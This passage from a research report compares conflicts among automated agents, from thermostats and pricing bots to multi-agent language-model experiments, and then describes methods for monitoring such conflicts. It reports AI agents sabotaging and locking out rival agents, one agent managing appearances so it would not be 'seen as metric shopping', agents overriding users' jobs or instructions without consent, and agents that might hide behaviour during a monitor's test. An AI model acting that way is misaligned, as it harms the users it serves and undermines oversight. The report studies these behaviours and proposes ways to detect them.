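The fights over humidity in data centres described earlier are a familiar case from buildings, but their cost is poorly documented. ENERGY STAR notes that early papers called the situation "extremely common", and cites one from 2003. Slides from 2015 by EPRI, an American electricity research institute, mention units with independent controls cooling, heating, humidifying and drying at the same time. A data-centre design guide, *Mechanical*, lists wrong setpoints and failed sensors among the causes.

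None of these sources measures the energy that a fight wastes. The nearest figure comes from ENERGY STAR's description of a data centre run by the bank BNY Mellon. When the bank switched its humidity targets from relative humidity to dew point, the humidifiers went from running 80 per cent of the time to 20 per cent. Relative humidity depends on both temperature and the amount of water in the air, so two units with identical settings can work against each other if one stands in a warmer spot. Using dew point removes that source of conflict. Some of the reduction may therefore have come from ending fights, but the figure doesn't separate this from other effects.

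A failure in cloud software is much better documented, although the conflict consisted of a single overwrite. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) explains an outage that began at 11:48 pm Pacific time on 19 October 2025. Many other services depend on DynamoDB, a database service, and find it through a DNS record, an entry in the internet's address book. This record was the shared quantity. One program regularly produced a new plan for the record's contents, and three identical programs, called Enactors, worked independently to apply the latest plan, so that updates would continue if one of them failed.

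Each Enactor checked only once, before it started, that its plan was newer than the current one. That night, while one Enactor was running unusually late, a second applied a much newer plan and began deleting old ones. The late Enactor then overwrote the new plan with its old one, and the second Enactor deleted that old plan while it was in use. This emptied the record and left the system in a state that no Enactor could repair.

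Engineers identified the fault within 50 minutes and restored the record at 2:25 am, but the wider disruption lasted more than 14 hours, until the next afternoon. A livelock caused part of the delay. A program that managed physical servers had to renew a lease on each one, but there were so many servers that the leases timed out before it could finish. It queued the work again and made no progress until engineers held back new requests and restarted it. AWS switched off the DNS automation worldwide until it could add protections.

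The Enactors had the same owner and purpose, and their targets differed only because one plan was out of date. The outcome was an empty record, which neither plan called for and which was worse than either target.

### The Nagoya accident

In the most serious of these cases, one of the two parties was human, and both controlled the aircraft's pitch, the angle of its nose. On 26 April 1994, a China Airlines Airbus A300 crashed while landing at Nagoya, Japan, killing 264 of the 271 people on board. According to the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996), the first officer was flying the approach by hand when he accidentally triggered the *go-around* lever, which sets the aircraft to abandon its landing and climb away. The captain noticed and told him to disengage the mode, but it stayed on. Thirteen seconds after the first officer's mistake,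 the crew engaged both autopilots. The autopilots were now set to climb, while the first officer pushed the control wheel forward to descend to the runway.

The pilot's control wheel moved the elevators, the hinged surfaces at the back of the tailplane, while the autopilot tilted the tailplane itself, called the horizontal stabilizer. In about 18 seconds the stabilizer went from −5.3 to −12.3 degrees, close to its limit for raising the nose. The elevators kept moving in the nose-down direction and were near their own limit when the captain took over at about 510 feet. The aircraft had continued its approach until then.

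Opposed effort built up here as it did between the two integral controllers. According to the aircraft's operating manual, if a pilot uses the elevators to work against the autopilot, the autopilot moves the stabilizer to keep the aircraft on its set path. The autopilots were on for only 30 seconds, but the stabilizer, which held the accumulated effort, stayed at −12.3 degrees for more than 20 seconds after they were off.

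Automatic stall protection then increased engine thrust, which pushed the nose up further. The captain gave up the landing, and the aircraft climbed steeply, lost speed and stalled. It hit the ground 87 seconds after the crew had engaged the autopilots.

The conflict between stabilizer and elevators was one of 12 factors the commission listed. Others included poor coordination between the pilots, the captain's late takeover and unclear descriptions in the manual. A crew that understood what was happening could have disconnected the autopilot, but no warning directly indicated that the stabilizer was so far out of position. An earlier Airbus design had a sound that signalled stabilizer movement under autopilot, but Airbus had removed it.

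Similar conflicts in 1985, 1989 and 1991 had also left aircraft out of trim. Airbus had since offered a modification that disconnected the autopilot if a pilot pushed hard enough on the wheel in go-around mode above 400 feet. The autopilots at Nagoya were working against the first officer above that height. But Airbus had only recommended the change, not made it mandatory. China Airlines received the notice in July 1993 and decided to make the change when the flight computers next needed repair.

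### A price with no resting point

In all these cases, each agent's target did not depend on what the other agent did. When each target depends on the other agent's latest move, the agents may never reach a standoff. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes how a colleague went to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook, in 2011. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of the two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

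Eisen watched the prices and worked out the rule, which Adweek quotes. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a rival, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's. The two factors multiply to 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27 per cent a day and doubled roughly every three days. Ten rounds take the cheaper copy from $1.73 million to $18.65 million and the more expensive one to $23.7 million. This matches the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April that The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011) reports. Profnath then noticed and intervened.

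Both rules hold only at a price of zero, and any price above zero grows without limit. If the two factors had multiplied to less than one, the same programs would have driven both prices towards zero. The sellers also had no single shared quantity, since each set only its own price. Each program's move raised the other's target, so the moves didn't cancel out and both prices kept rising. That made the loop easier to spot than a standoff, because people notice a textbook priced at $1.7 million.

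### Common features and missing cases

Apart from the radio tests, which researchers set up to conflict, nearly all the fights over a shared quantity arose between agents whose principals agreed or were the same. The bots' developers did not disagree about references or link format. One company ran all the Enactors. The first officer at Nagoya had accidentally selected the mode he then fought. The targets differed because of a bug, an outdated plan, a pilot's mistake, or two reasonable tasks that nobody had compared.

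Fights between bots usually ended once someone noticed them. CyberBot II's developer acted as soon as people complained. The dispute over Mathbot's index, however, led to two months of argument after it was noticed. It is the only case here that resembles two occupants who want different temperatures. Outside the radio tests, people had to find the conflict. None of the automated agents could detect that another agent was undoing its work.

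Conflicts between automated systems are more likely to be documented when they are easy to see or do serious harm. Wikipedia's edit history is public, fatal air crashes lead to official investigations, and a large outage puts pressure on a company to explain it. Two air conditioners that work against each other in a comfortable room waste electricity, but they leave no public record and prompt no investigation. Even studies that measure energy use can miss such a conflict. *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings* (2026) cites a review of 80 field tests of advanced controls in commercial buildings. In 46 of them, the new controls ran only part of the building, and none of those 46 explicitly accounted for heat flowing to or from neighbouring zones when reporting savings. If the new controls made the old ones in neighbouring zones work harder, the test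 could have counted the result as a saving.

Only Wikipedia offers a rough idea of how common such conflicts are. Geiger and Halfaker found that between 0.5 and 1 per cent of bots' edits to articles were reverts of other bots. If 0.5 per cent of those reverts were real conflict, that would be one in every 20,000 to 40,000 bot edits to articles. At their upper limit of 4 per cent, it would be one in 2,500 to 5,000. But Wikipedia's bots generally need approval for each task, administrators can block them, and anyone can complain to their developers. Tsvetkova and colleagues warn that this may make Wikipedia unrepresentative, so the rate could be much higher where nobody approves or watches the agents.

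## What do language-model agents do when their instructions conflict, and what helps?

Language-model agents can notice that another agent is undoing their work, which none of the automated systems in the last section could do. But noticing doesn't always end the conflict. In the one experiment that gave agents completely incompatible instructions, they soon discovered each other and began to fight. Researchers have mostly tested remedies on milder conflicts. The most useful remedies there were a stated order of priority and a check that made agents read their messages before acting.

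### Three agents and one backend

In August 2026 Anthropic reported a test in which it gave three copies of one Claude model conflicting instructions. Each copy had to rewrite the same Python backend, the part of an application that runs on a server, in a different programming language. The copies worked on separate virtual machines, the backend ran on a fourth, and no copy knew at first that the others existed. Each run covered four hours, and each model went through 120 runs. Anthropic based the test on behaviour it had already seen in real deployments.

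All the models soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They stopped each other's programs, set these attacks to repeat automatically, disguised their own software as a rival's, and cut off each other's access to the server.

Anthropic sorted the runs by how they ended:

- *force*: one agent locked the others out;
- *passivity*: all the agents but one refused to carry on;
- *truce*: all the agents agreed on a way to end the conflict, such as standing down;
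- *not settled*: the fight was still going on when the run ended.

With Mythos 5, about 118 of 120 runs (98 per cent) ended in a truce. Sonnet 5 had the next highest share of truces. According to the company blog Hyrax, force ended 61 per cent of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and 60 per cent of runs with Opus 4.6, both older models. Dozens of runs with these two models were still unresolved after four hours, whereas most runs with Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models settled within two hours.

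The 98 per cent figure is based only on how runs ended, so it leaves out some of the fighting. In some runs with Mythos 5 and the earlier Mythos Preview, one agent first won by force, then gave up its victory and joined a truce. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and that they can take forceful action sooner.

All three agents in a run were copies of one model, which could have made a truce easier or harder to reach. Copies tend to make the same choices. In another Anthropic experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave a branch of code the same name. Agents that think alike may find it easier to agree on a truce. But when copies that could talk to each other played a repeated prisoner's dilemma, they all adopted the same strategy and defected at the same time. Agents from different companies might behave quite differently.

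### Contests and abandoned instructions

In several runs with Mythos 5, the agents settled the matter with a tournament that compared how well the application performed in each language. The winner took over the codebase. The Rust agent expected to win because Rust is known for fast programs. In its reasoning, it called the tournament "self-serving but genuinely principled" and looked for measures that would favour Rust but seem neutral to the others. It also warned itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping", which is a worry more about appearances than about fairness. The Go and TypeScript agents lost and conceded gracefully.

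In a contest like this, the agents disagree about the metric instead of the language. Speed favours Rust, but a company whose programmers all know TypeScript might care more about who can maintain the code. The choice of metric largely determines the winner, so an agent that argues well for its preferred metric has the same kind of advantage as a heater with more power.

The losing agents also abandoned their users' instructions in a deal the users had not approved. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, raises this problem. In other runs, the agents removed their malicious code, explained the conflict and asked a person to step in, which returned the decision to the principals. Anthropic counts both outcomes as truces, so its 98 per cent figure doesn't show how often the users had a say.

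### How this differs from two thermostats

No language lies between Rust and Go, so these agents could not settle at a compromise as the thermostats did. Either one agent wins, the agents keep replacing each other's code indefinitely, or they reach an agreement.

The agents could also attack each other, whereas the thermostats could act only on the temperature. A heater that overpowers a cooler must keep cancelling the cooler's output for as long as both run, but an agent that locks out its rivals cuts their maximum effort to zero and can then stop opposing them.

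This makes it valuable to strike first. Suppose an agent cares only about its own instruction, and a person asked to decide would be equally likely to choose any of the three languages. Asking that person gives the agent a one-in-three chance of getting its language, while a successful lockout makes that nearly certain until somebody reverses the lockout. Such an agent would attack as soon as it could and expect the others to do the same. The truces therefore suggest that agents gave weight to something besides the instruction, such as the interests of the other users or what their own user would approve of. One Mythos Preview agent considering a lockout noted that it was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but also that the alternative might be an endless war that made the server unusable.

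Anthropic suspects that successful coordination has two components. The first is considering what the other agents are trying to do and how they will react, which Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 repeatedly failed to do. The second is for a model that can work without supervision to also have the judgement to stop and ask a person when its instructions turn out to be ambiguous.

The earlier point about effort that uses few resources does apply here. In a separate Anthropic experiment, agents managed jobs for a system with limited bandwidth and had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one per 20,000 requests.

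### An agent for each user, or one for everybody

Most people who share a resource do not want things as incompatible as three different languages. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied requests that compete with each other but leave room for useful compromises. They compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a *coordinator*, a single agent that served everybody. Some teams could exchange messages and others could not. The study covered five models and 77 scenarios in four environments:

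- between 4 and 16 researchers share a computing budget that is too small for all their jobs;
- four programmers each want a fix merged before a software release closes, but there are too few machines to test every fix in time;
- urgent patients need same-day appointments at a clinic whose calendar is full, so that each booking displaces a routine patient, who then needs a new one;
- a group shares a food order, a restaurant reservation or a trip, and one member has made a special request.

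The coordinator did better in all four. The table gives the results, in per cent, for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, whose teams could exchange messages.

| Environment and measure | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, team | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget: share of best possible value | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Software release: share of best possible value | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
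| Clinic: urgent patient booked and displaced patient rebooked | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |
| Group orders: special request honoured | 88 | 44 | 75 | 37 |

The budget teams mostly failed by doing too little. Jobs started automatically, so if nobody intervened, some of the budget went to jobs that it was too small to finish. In one scenario, four users' jobs needed 288 million tokens (the units of text by which AI companies charge), but the budget was 100 million. As the teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of agents that took any action fell from 66 to 10 per cent for Sonnet 5, and from 82 to 25 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol.

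Some models instead interfered with other users' jobs. Any agent could cancel or shrink any job, and the OpenAI and Qwen agents did this to other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 averaged 0.59, and Opus 5 never did it. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, presumably because it freed tokens for more valuable work. Judging agents only by the total score would therefore reward them for overriding people. Another language model judged whether there had been consent, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgments against human ones.

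In the clinic, results depended heavily on whether a patient's details arrived in one call or over several. GPT-5.6-sol's team succeeded in 92.8 per cent of cases when the details came in a single call, but in only 56.9 per cent when they came over several. Its coordinator's success rate fell only from 96.8 to 92.6 per cent. In 80 per cent of the scattered-detail cases that Opus 5's team failed, one of the agents had all the relevant facts by the end, so missing information was not the whole problem.

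Talking did not reliably help at the clinic either. Silent teams did at least as well as talking ones with every model but one, and with Opus 5 they did much better, at 81.0 per cent against 69.5 for talking teams. Silent teams could still communicate indirectly through the clinic's shared patient notes. In the computing-budget test, where agents had no such notes, silent teams of Opus 5 reached only 7 per cent of the best possible value.

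The first two environments resemble overuse of a shared resource more than a conflict over targets, since a bigger budget or more test machines would remove the problem. The group orders are more like the thermostats. In the trip scenarios, the travellers' payments must add up to the price of the lodging, and a user may ask to pay more than an even share so that others pay less. An agent that assumed equal shares would treat that request as an error and correct it.

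Depending on the model, 65 to 77 per cent of team runs contained at least one *override*, an edit that moved the order or booking further from the special request. One Sonnet 5 run contained 519 of them. Agents can remove the same dish hundreds of times only if it keeps being put back, so the longest of these runs were probably livelocks. By the time the order went in, agents had restored the request in 45 per cent of the Opus 5 runs with an override and 36 per cent of the Sonnet 5 ones.

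### When one agent serves several users

Agents can't conflict with each other if everyone uses the same one, but that agent still has to handle disagreements between its users. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 26 models on this in *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*. In one test, a model receives requests from several people at once, each with a stated level of authority. For example, a chief executive might want to stop developing a product while an engineer wants to continue and blog about it. The model should obey the person with more authority and follow every detail of the requests it accepts, such as a word limit.

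Nearly every model was less accurate when the users disagreed than when they agreed. Accuracy fell from 86 to 62 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5, from 94.2 to 86.8 for GPT-5.6-Sol, and from 94.2 to 91.2 for GLM-5.3, an open-weight model.

Conflict may not explain the whole drop. As a control, Yang and colleagues gave four older models only the requests of the users with the most authority. If conflict alone had caused the drop, accuracy should have returned to its level when users agreed. Qwen3-30B's did, rising from 60.2 to 71.2 per cent, slightly above its 69.0 when users agreed. GPT-4o-mini recovered about a third of its loss. But GPT-5.2 stayed at about 77 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 73.6 to 66.5, far below its 90.9 when users agreed. For those two models, the requests in the conflict scenarios were probably harder to carry out even without the conflict.

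Meeting scheduling gave clearer evidence that serving several people is difficult in itself. A meeting has one time, and each participant limits the choice. Yang and colleagues kept the participants' calendars the same but let one organiser speak for all of them. The success rates of all four models they tested rose by 15 to 32 percentage points, so a large part of the difficulty was keeping track of who had said what.

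A written policy on whose requests should take priority raised Qwen3-30B's accuracy by 7.3 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 4.5's by 5.8. The changes for the other two models could have been chance. Removing the lower-ranking users' requests beforehand raised GPT-4o-mini's accuracy by 15.3 points but didn't help Qwen3-30B, perhaps because some of those requests contained context that it needed. Claude Sonnet 4.5's accuracy fell by 6.7 points when the person with the most authority had a junior job title, despite instructions that titles did not count.

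### Leaders and priorities

Anthropic does not report testing any remedy in the fight over the backend, so the evidence on remedies comes from the milder conflicts. Paliskara and colleagues added a lead, an extra agent with no jobs of its own, to the teams that shared a computing budget. The lead either made all the changes itself or only advised the others. Both kinds of lead helped at every team size, by 13 to 57 points. When the lead also had instructions to rank jobs strictly by value relative to the resources they used, teams of four and eight did better than the coordinator.

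That comparison is biased towards the leads, because even the simplest lead was told to put the budget where it would do the most good and not to aim for equal shares, while the coordinator was told, at the end of its instructions, to do its best for everyone. The benefit may have come from what the leads were told as much as from having a lead.

The software-release test separates the two. In its hardest scenario, testing all four fixes takes 130 minutes but the release closes after 105, so the best plan is to complete three fixes and drop the least important. The table shows the value of the merged fixes as a percentage of that plan's value.

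| Arrangement | Opus 5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 79 | 79 |
| Team of four agents | 65 | 55 |
| Team with a lead that has no guidance | 38 | 44 |
| Team with a lead, and all know the priority order | 45 | 67 |
| The same, and the lead drops the last fix at once | 95 | 96 |
| Team without a lead, and all know the order | 97 | 67 |
| The same, and the owner of the last fix stands down | 83 | 95 |

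A lead without guidance made the teams worse. A lead that knew the release manager's order of priority helped Opus 5 little until it also had to announce at the start that the last fix would be left out. That announcement freed the test machine for fixes that could still make the deadline. Without a lead, the order alone was enough for Opus 5, but Sonnet 5 also needed the rule about standing down. The arrangements with a priority order had only four or five runs each in this scenario, so a difference such as that between 97 and 83 may be due to chance. The other two scenarios had less room for improvement, since ordinary teams already reached about 90 per cent.

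The priority order worked because a person had already decided whose request mattered least. If nobody has decided that, the users first need a mediator or a voting rule to set the order.

Job titles alone may not help much. Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game over 12 hours. Some groups chose their own organisation, some were given suggested teams, and some had a chief executive agent that assigned work to the rest. The different instructions had little effect, and all the games were bad.

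### Reading messages before acting

The group orders needed a different remedy. In 94 to 99 per cent of the team runs that reached the point of placing an order, the agent about to place it had received a message about the special request. But the message was in the agent's *context*, the text that the model processes, in only 47 to 67 per cent of those runs. The rest of the time it was still waiting for the agent's next turn. The fault resembles the outdated check behind the Amazon outage. When the agent had the message in context, the order honoured the request in 56 to 68 per cent of runs, depending on the model, compared with 19 to 36 per cent otherwise.

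Paliskara and colleagues repeated failed runs with various changes, and also with no change, because the agents behave differently each time. Repetition alone rescued 45.5 per cent of the failed Opus 5 runs and 30.3 per cent of the Sonnet 5 ones. Letting only a designated lead place the order, a simple form of ownership, did no better, at 47.4 and 29.4 per cent. Blocking the order while the agent had unread messages raised the rates to 73.1 and 62.3 per cent. A designated lead can still order too early, and the block prevents this.

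Written rules were weaker here than the block built into the ordering system. In one test, every agent's instructions included house rules, such as not changing another person's items without permission from that person's agent. The share of runs that honoured the request rose from 44 to 58 per cent for Opus 5 and from 37 to 61 per cent for Sonnet 5, still well below the 88 and 75 per cent achieved with the coordinator. Agents still broke the rules, and more than 90 per cent of the overrides to other people's items came before any message from the owner's agent.

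Instructions worked much better in the clinic. The best set told agents to book a same-day visit instead of offering an alternative, to act on information about a patient even if it came from another caller, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent for Opus 5 and from 65.3 to 91.8 per cent for Sonnet 5. Both rates were higher than those of the two coordinators, which worked without these instructions. Instructions probably helped more in the clinic because they told each agent how to finish its own task, while the house rules mostly asked agents to hold back and wait for others.

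### Teams with a shared goal

A leader and a written specification have also helped teams whose members did not disagree. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) studied safety lapses in groups of Claude agents that worked towards a shared goal but faced a conflict within the task. Its results therefore bear only indirectly on agents with rival targets.

In one task, agents built a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The safety goal was to catch at least 95 per cent of cases, and the business goal was to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500, so the business goal allowed treating at most 14 of the 100 patients in the test. The safety goal required treating at least 27, because 28 had sepsis. Every agent knew about both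 goals.

A single agent usually caught more cases than a team with one manager and eight programmers. With Mythos Preview, the team's detection rate was 59 percentage points lower. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but about 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points. So neither a model's general ability nor its result on one task predicts how its teams will do on another.

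Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to somebody else. Each programmer had one part of the program, and teams were less likely than a single agent to test the whole program on real data or to fix a harm they had found. When the researchers adjusted for whether the agents in a run tested the program, found the harm and tried to fix it, the average gap between single agents and teams shrank from 24 points to 4. These behaviours explained much less of the gap in the news task.

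Having agents review each other's work did not reliably close the gap, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. A group chat helped Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 somewhat on the sepsis task but was unreliable overall. Making one programmer responsible for the whole system's safety, with authority to change any file, worked better, though unevenly across models. The most reliable arrangement combined this safety lead with a written safety specification that the manager shared with everyone before work began. It brought all five models' sepsis teams back to the level of a single agent. On the news task, it closed most of the gap for every model except Opus 4.6, whose team remained 8 points behind.

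The lead and the document seem to help in different ways. Runs with a safety lead included more testing and repairs. The document on its own made agents' decisions more cautious but didn't change how often they tested the program or found harm. The safety lead had an easier job than it would have among agents serving rival users, because no agent on the team had a user who would lose if more cases of sepsis were caught.

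## How can such a conflict be detected among deployed agents?

A monitor has to record what each agent does, because the shared quantity can stay steady while the agents push harder and harder against each other. The room is at 22 degrees whether the heater and the cooler are both at 20 units or both off, so the conflict shows up only on the electricity meters.

Disturbing the room doesn't show whether the two machines are in conflict, because together they resist a draught exactly as a single, stronger controller set to 22 would.

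### A measure of cancelled effort

If a monitor knows every agent's effort, a simple ratio gives the share that cancels out. It is an illustration, not an established index:

cancelled share = 1 − |sum of efforts| / sum of |efforts|

The vertical bars mean size without direction. For efforts of −20 and +20, the sum is 0 and the sizes add up to 40, so the share is 1. For two heaters at +10 each, the share is 0. When a heater adds three kilowatts and a cooler removes two, the share is 0.8, because four of the five kilowatts cancel.

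The share doesn't depend on how hard the agents push. For the two learning programs described earlier, it is 1 after the first step, when each effort has a size of 0.4, and still 1 when each has reached 20. A monitor should therefore also track the amount of effort cancelled on each side. To calculate this amount, the monitor adds up the sizes of the individual efforts, subtracts the size of their net effort, and halves the result. In this example, the amount rises from 0.4 to 20.

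Both numbers also change with the weather. During the open-window draught, the heater ran at 24.8 units and the cooler at 15.2, which gives a share of 0.76 and a cancelled amount of 15.2. The conflict looks milder even though neither owner has changed a target.

The formula fails if the efforts are in different units. An air conditioner may use one kilowatt of electricity to remove three kilowatts of heat. Against a three-kilowatt heater, all the heating and cooling cancels, but a monitor that reads the electricity meters calculates a cancelled share of 0.5 instead of 1. The monitor needs to convert each effort into its effect on the shared quantity. This is harder for software agents, since few people could say how many extra servers equal one improvement to a website's code.

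Delays cause a second error. Suppose the heater runs at 20 units for an hour and the cooler then does the same. The share is 0 when measured hour by hour, but 1 when measured over both hours. A long window catches slow conflicts, but it also counts heating a home in the morning and cooling it in the afternoon as a conflict. The window should roughly match the time the agents take to respond to each other, which is seconds in an aircraft and can be a month or more on Wikipedia.

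Some opposition is also deliberate. An air conditioner that dries the air by chilling and then reheating it has a high cancelled share even when it works properly. Someone has to keep a list of such arrangements, or the monitor will raise false alarms until people ignore it.

The measure can't detect a conflict that one agent has won by force. If an agent locks its rivals out of a server, for example, their effort drops to zero and so does the cancelled share, just as if the agents had reached an agreement. A monitor can catch this only if it also records rejected attempts and lost permissions.

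### Reversals and repeated states

For files and settings, the basic record is a log of writes. Each entry needs to include the agent, its principal, the time, the old value and the new one. If two agents use the same service account, their conflict appears in the log as one account repeatedly reversing its own changes.

A monitor can use such a log to count *mutual reversals*. A write is a reversal if it restores a value that another agent had replaced. Suppose the support agent raises the number of servers from 10 to 14, the finance agent restores 10, and the support agent restores 14. The second and third writes are both reversals, and they are mutual because each agent has reversed the other on the same setting.

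In a conflict, unlike in routine maintenance, the agent whose change was undone changes the same setting back. An alarm for every revert between bots on Wikipedia would have gone off more than half a million times in articles alone, nearly always for harmless updates. An alarm that waited for the reverted bot to revert back on the same page would have ignored about 94 per cent of those cases but still have caught the two bots that reverted each other 396 times on 15 pages.

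Exact matching misses an agent that replies with 11 servers instead of 10. For numbers, the monitor can count changes of direction, where one agent raises the value and another lowers it. For more complicated objects, it must evaluate the effect of an edit, as Paliskara and colleagues did when they counted overrides in group orders. This works only if the monitor has access to each member's request.

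A related method looks for situations that recur. *Graph Attention-Guided Search for Dense Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Jain, Okumura and colleagues, 2025) applies it in a route planner for simulated robots on a grid. A neural network suggests each robot's next step, and its suggestions sometimes lead to deadlock. The planner compares each new arrangement of the robots with several earlier ones, and flags any robot that is away from its goal and has the same position and neighbours as before. It then returns to the earlier arrangement and ignores the network's suggestions for that robot.

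All three conditions are useful. A robot at its goal should stay there, and one whose neighbours have changed may be waiting for traffic to clear. The same test would flag the server setting when it goes from 14 to 10 and back while the support agent is still dissatisfied. It would also flag two thermostats in a room that is 22 degrees at noon and again at one o'clock, but only if the monitor compares temperatures and ignores how hard each thermostat is working. If the monitor includes that effort, two integral controllers won't repeat a state until they reach their limits.

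Some conflicts never repeat a state. The two Amazon sellers' prices only went up, for example, and agents can keep blocking each other in new ways. Jain and colleagues' problem is also easier than that of most monitors, because their planner knows every robot's position and goal, and the goals are compatible.

### Agents that are stuck

An agent that has run at full power for a long time without reaching its target may be working against another agent, but it may also be too weak for the job, or the weather may be unusually cold. Two agents running at full power in opposite directions are much stronger evidence of a conflict.

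This alarm comes late, especially when the targets are close together and the efforts grow slowly. A monitor that tracks the difference between the two efforts can warn much sooner, because that difference grows steadily from the start. The monitor should also ignore agents whose limit is zero effort, since a backup heater that stays off while the main one keeps the house warm, for example, is working as intended.

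An agent can also check for itself whether it is stuck. Gafur, Kanagalingam and Ruskowski (2021), in *Dynamic collision avoidance for multiple robotic manipulators*, built this check into simulated robot arms that pick up objects in a shared space. Every 200 milliseconds, each arm plans its next few seconds of movement. It minimises a combination of its squared distance from its target position, its effort and the jerkiness of its motion, and it must stay clear of the paths the other arms have announced.

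Sometimes two arms block each other. Neither can move without raising its own cost, so both stay where they are, and Gafur and colleagues point out that this is a Nash equilibrium. Better planning by each arm separately would not free them. An arm reports a deadlock when two conditions hold:

- over the planning period, its predicted joint velocities change by no more than 0.0015 radians per second;
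- it is still at least 0.012 radians, or about 0.7 degrees, from its target.

The first condition is meant to catch an arm that has almost stopped. An arm moving at a constant speed would also meet it, but that is unlikely over a plan of two to four seconds. The arm sends its report, position and target to a coordinator. The coordinator then works out which arms are close enough to be involved and moves some of them aside.

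They tested groups of two, three and four arms, only in simulation, with five arrangements of objects for each group, and report that the arms reliably detected deadlocks in every case. They don't say how many false alarms there were. The arms' targets were compatible, since each arm could finish once another had moved out of the way.

Checking for the same two conditions, little movement and a remaining error, would also work in the room with the thermostats. At a steady 22 degrees, the heater could report that it was stuck below its target, and the cooler that it was stuck above its target. Neither would need data on the other's effort. If only one machine reported, the cause might be a weak motor or a stronger opposing machine that had already reached its target. If the temperature kept swinging, neither machine would report anything, so this check needs a count of reversals alongside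 it.

### The pause test

When watching the agents leaves the cause uncertain, a monitor can suspend one of them and record what the others do. In the room with two proportional controllers, both with a gain of 10, switching off the cooler lets the temperature rise from 22 to 23.8 degrees, and the heater's effort falls from 20 units to 1.8. This drop is evidence of conflict because most of the heater's effort had gone into cancelling the cooler.

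If the second machine were another heater set to 24, the result would be the opposite. Each heater would run at 0.95 units, and switching one off would raise the other's output to 1.8. So if the remaining agent works less when the other is suspended, the suspended agent was opposing it, and if it works more, the suspended agent was helping. If nothing changes, the two probably don't affect each other.

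With more agents, the test shows which ones are pushing in the same direction. Suppose three coolers are set to 20 and one heater is set to 24, all with a gain of 10. When one cooler stops, the heater's effort falls from 29.8 to 26.5, while each remaining cooler's rises from 10.2 to 13.5.

For agents that write to a setting, effort can be measured by counting writes. If the finance agent is paused and the support agent then makes one last change and leaves the setting alone, the two were probably fighting. The radio experiment in which a controller rejected one program's commands was in effect a long pause test, and the phones' download speeds became much steadier.

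The test can do harm. If the suspended cooler was protecting medicines, they get warm. Suddenly stopping one agent can also release the effort that the other has built up. In the earlier windup example, where the heater's limit was 30 but its controller had built up a total of 150, stopping the cooler would send the simplified room to 52 degrees and keep it there for more than four units of time. A real room would warm more gradually, which would give somebody time to stop the test. At Nagoya, the danger was the suspended agent's own accumulated effort, which remained in the stabilizer after the autopilots were off.

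A smaller intervention is safer. Turning the proportional cooler down by one unit warms the room by only 0.09 degrees and lowers the heater's effort by 0.91. But a passing cloud could have the same effect, so the monitor would have to repeat the change at random times and average the results. A small change can also fail to reveal a severe conflict. If both machines are at their limits of 30, turning the cooler down by one unit warms the room to 23 degrees, but this is still below the heater's target, so the heater stays at full power. The monitor should then treat the temperature change as a warning, even though the heater's effort hasn't fallen.

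Language-model agents pose risks that thermostats don't. An agent might use its rival's absence to lock the rival out permanently, or it might recognise the test and hold back until the test ends.

### Inferring targets from behaviour

Once a monitor has found a conflict, it helps to know each agent's target. In the simplest case, two readings are enough to work it out. The heater's effort was 20 units at 22 degrees and 24.8 during the draught, when the room was at 21.52. Its gain is therefore about 10 units of effort per degree of cooling, and its effort would fall to zero at 24 degrees, which is its target.

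A single reading would not be enough to identify an agent's gain and target. An effort of 20 units at 22 degrees fits a gain of 10 and a target of 24, but also a gain of 20 and a target of 23, or a gain of 4 and a target of 27. A standoff is therefore an obstacle here too, because it holds the temperature steady. The draught helps by changing the temperature.

*Inverse optimal control* extends this idea to agents that plan ahead. Ordinary optimal control starts with an agent's costs and calculates its best actions. The inverse problem starts with the actions and looks for costs that would make them best. Li, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Optimal Control for Linear Quadratic Tracking with Unknown Target States*, study an agent that minimises the expected sum, over a fixed number of steps, of

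Q(x − d)² + Ru²

Here x is the state, d the target, u the effort, and Q and R the weights on error and effort. (With several variables, Q and R are matrices.) The best effort at each step is a straight-line function of the state,

u = Ψx + ψ

The slope Ψ depends on the weights but not on the target, while the constant ψ depends on both. The method builds a set of linear equations from the observed states and efforts, solves them for Q, R and the product Qd, then calculates d.

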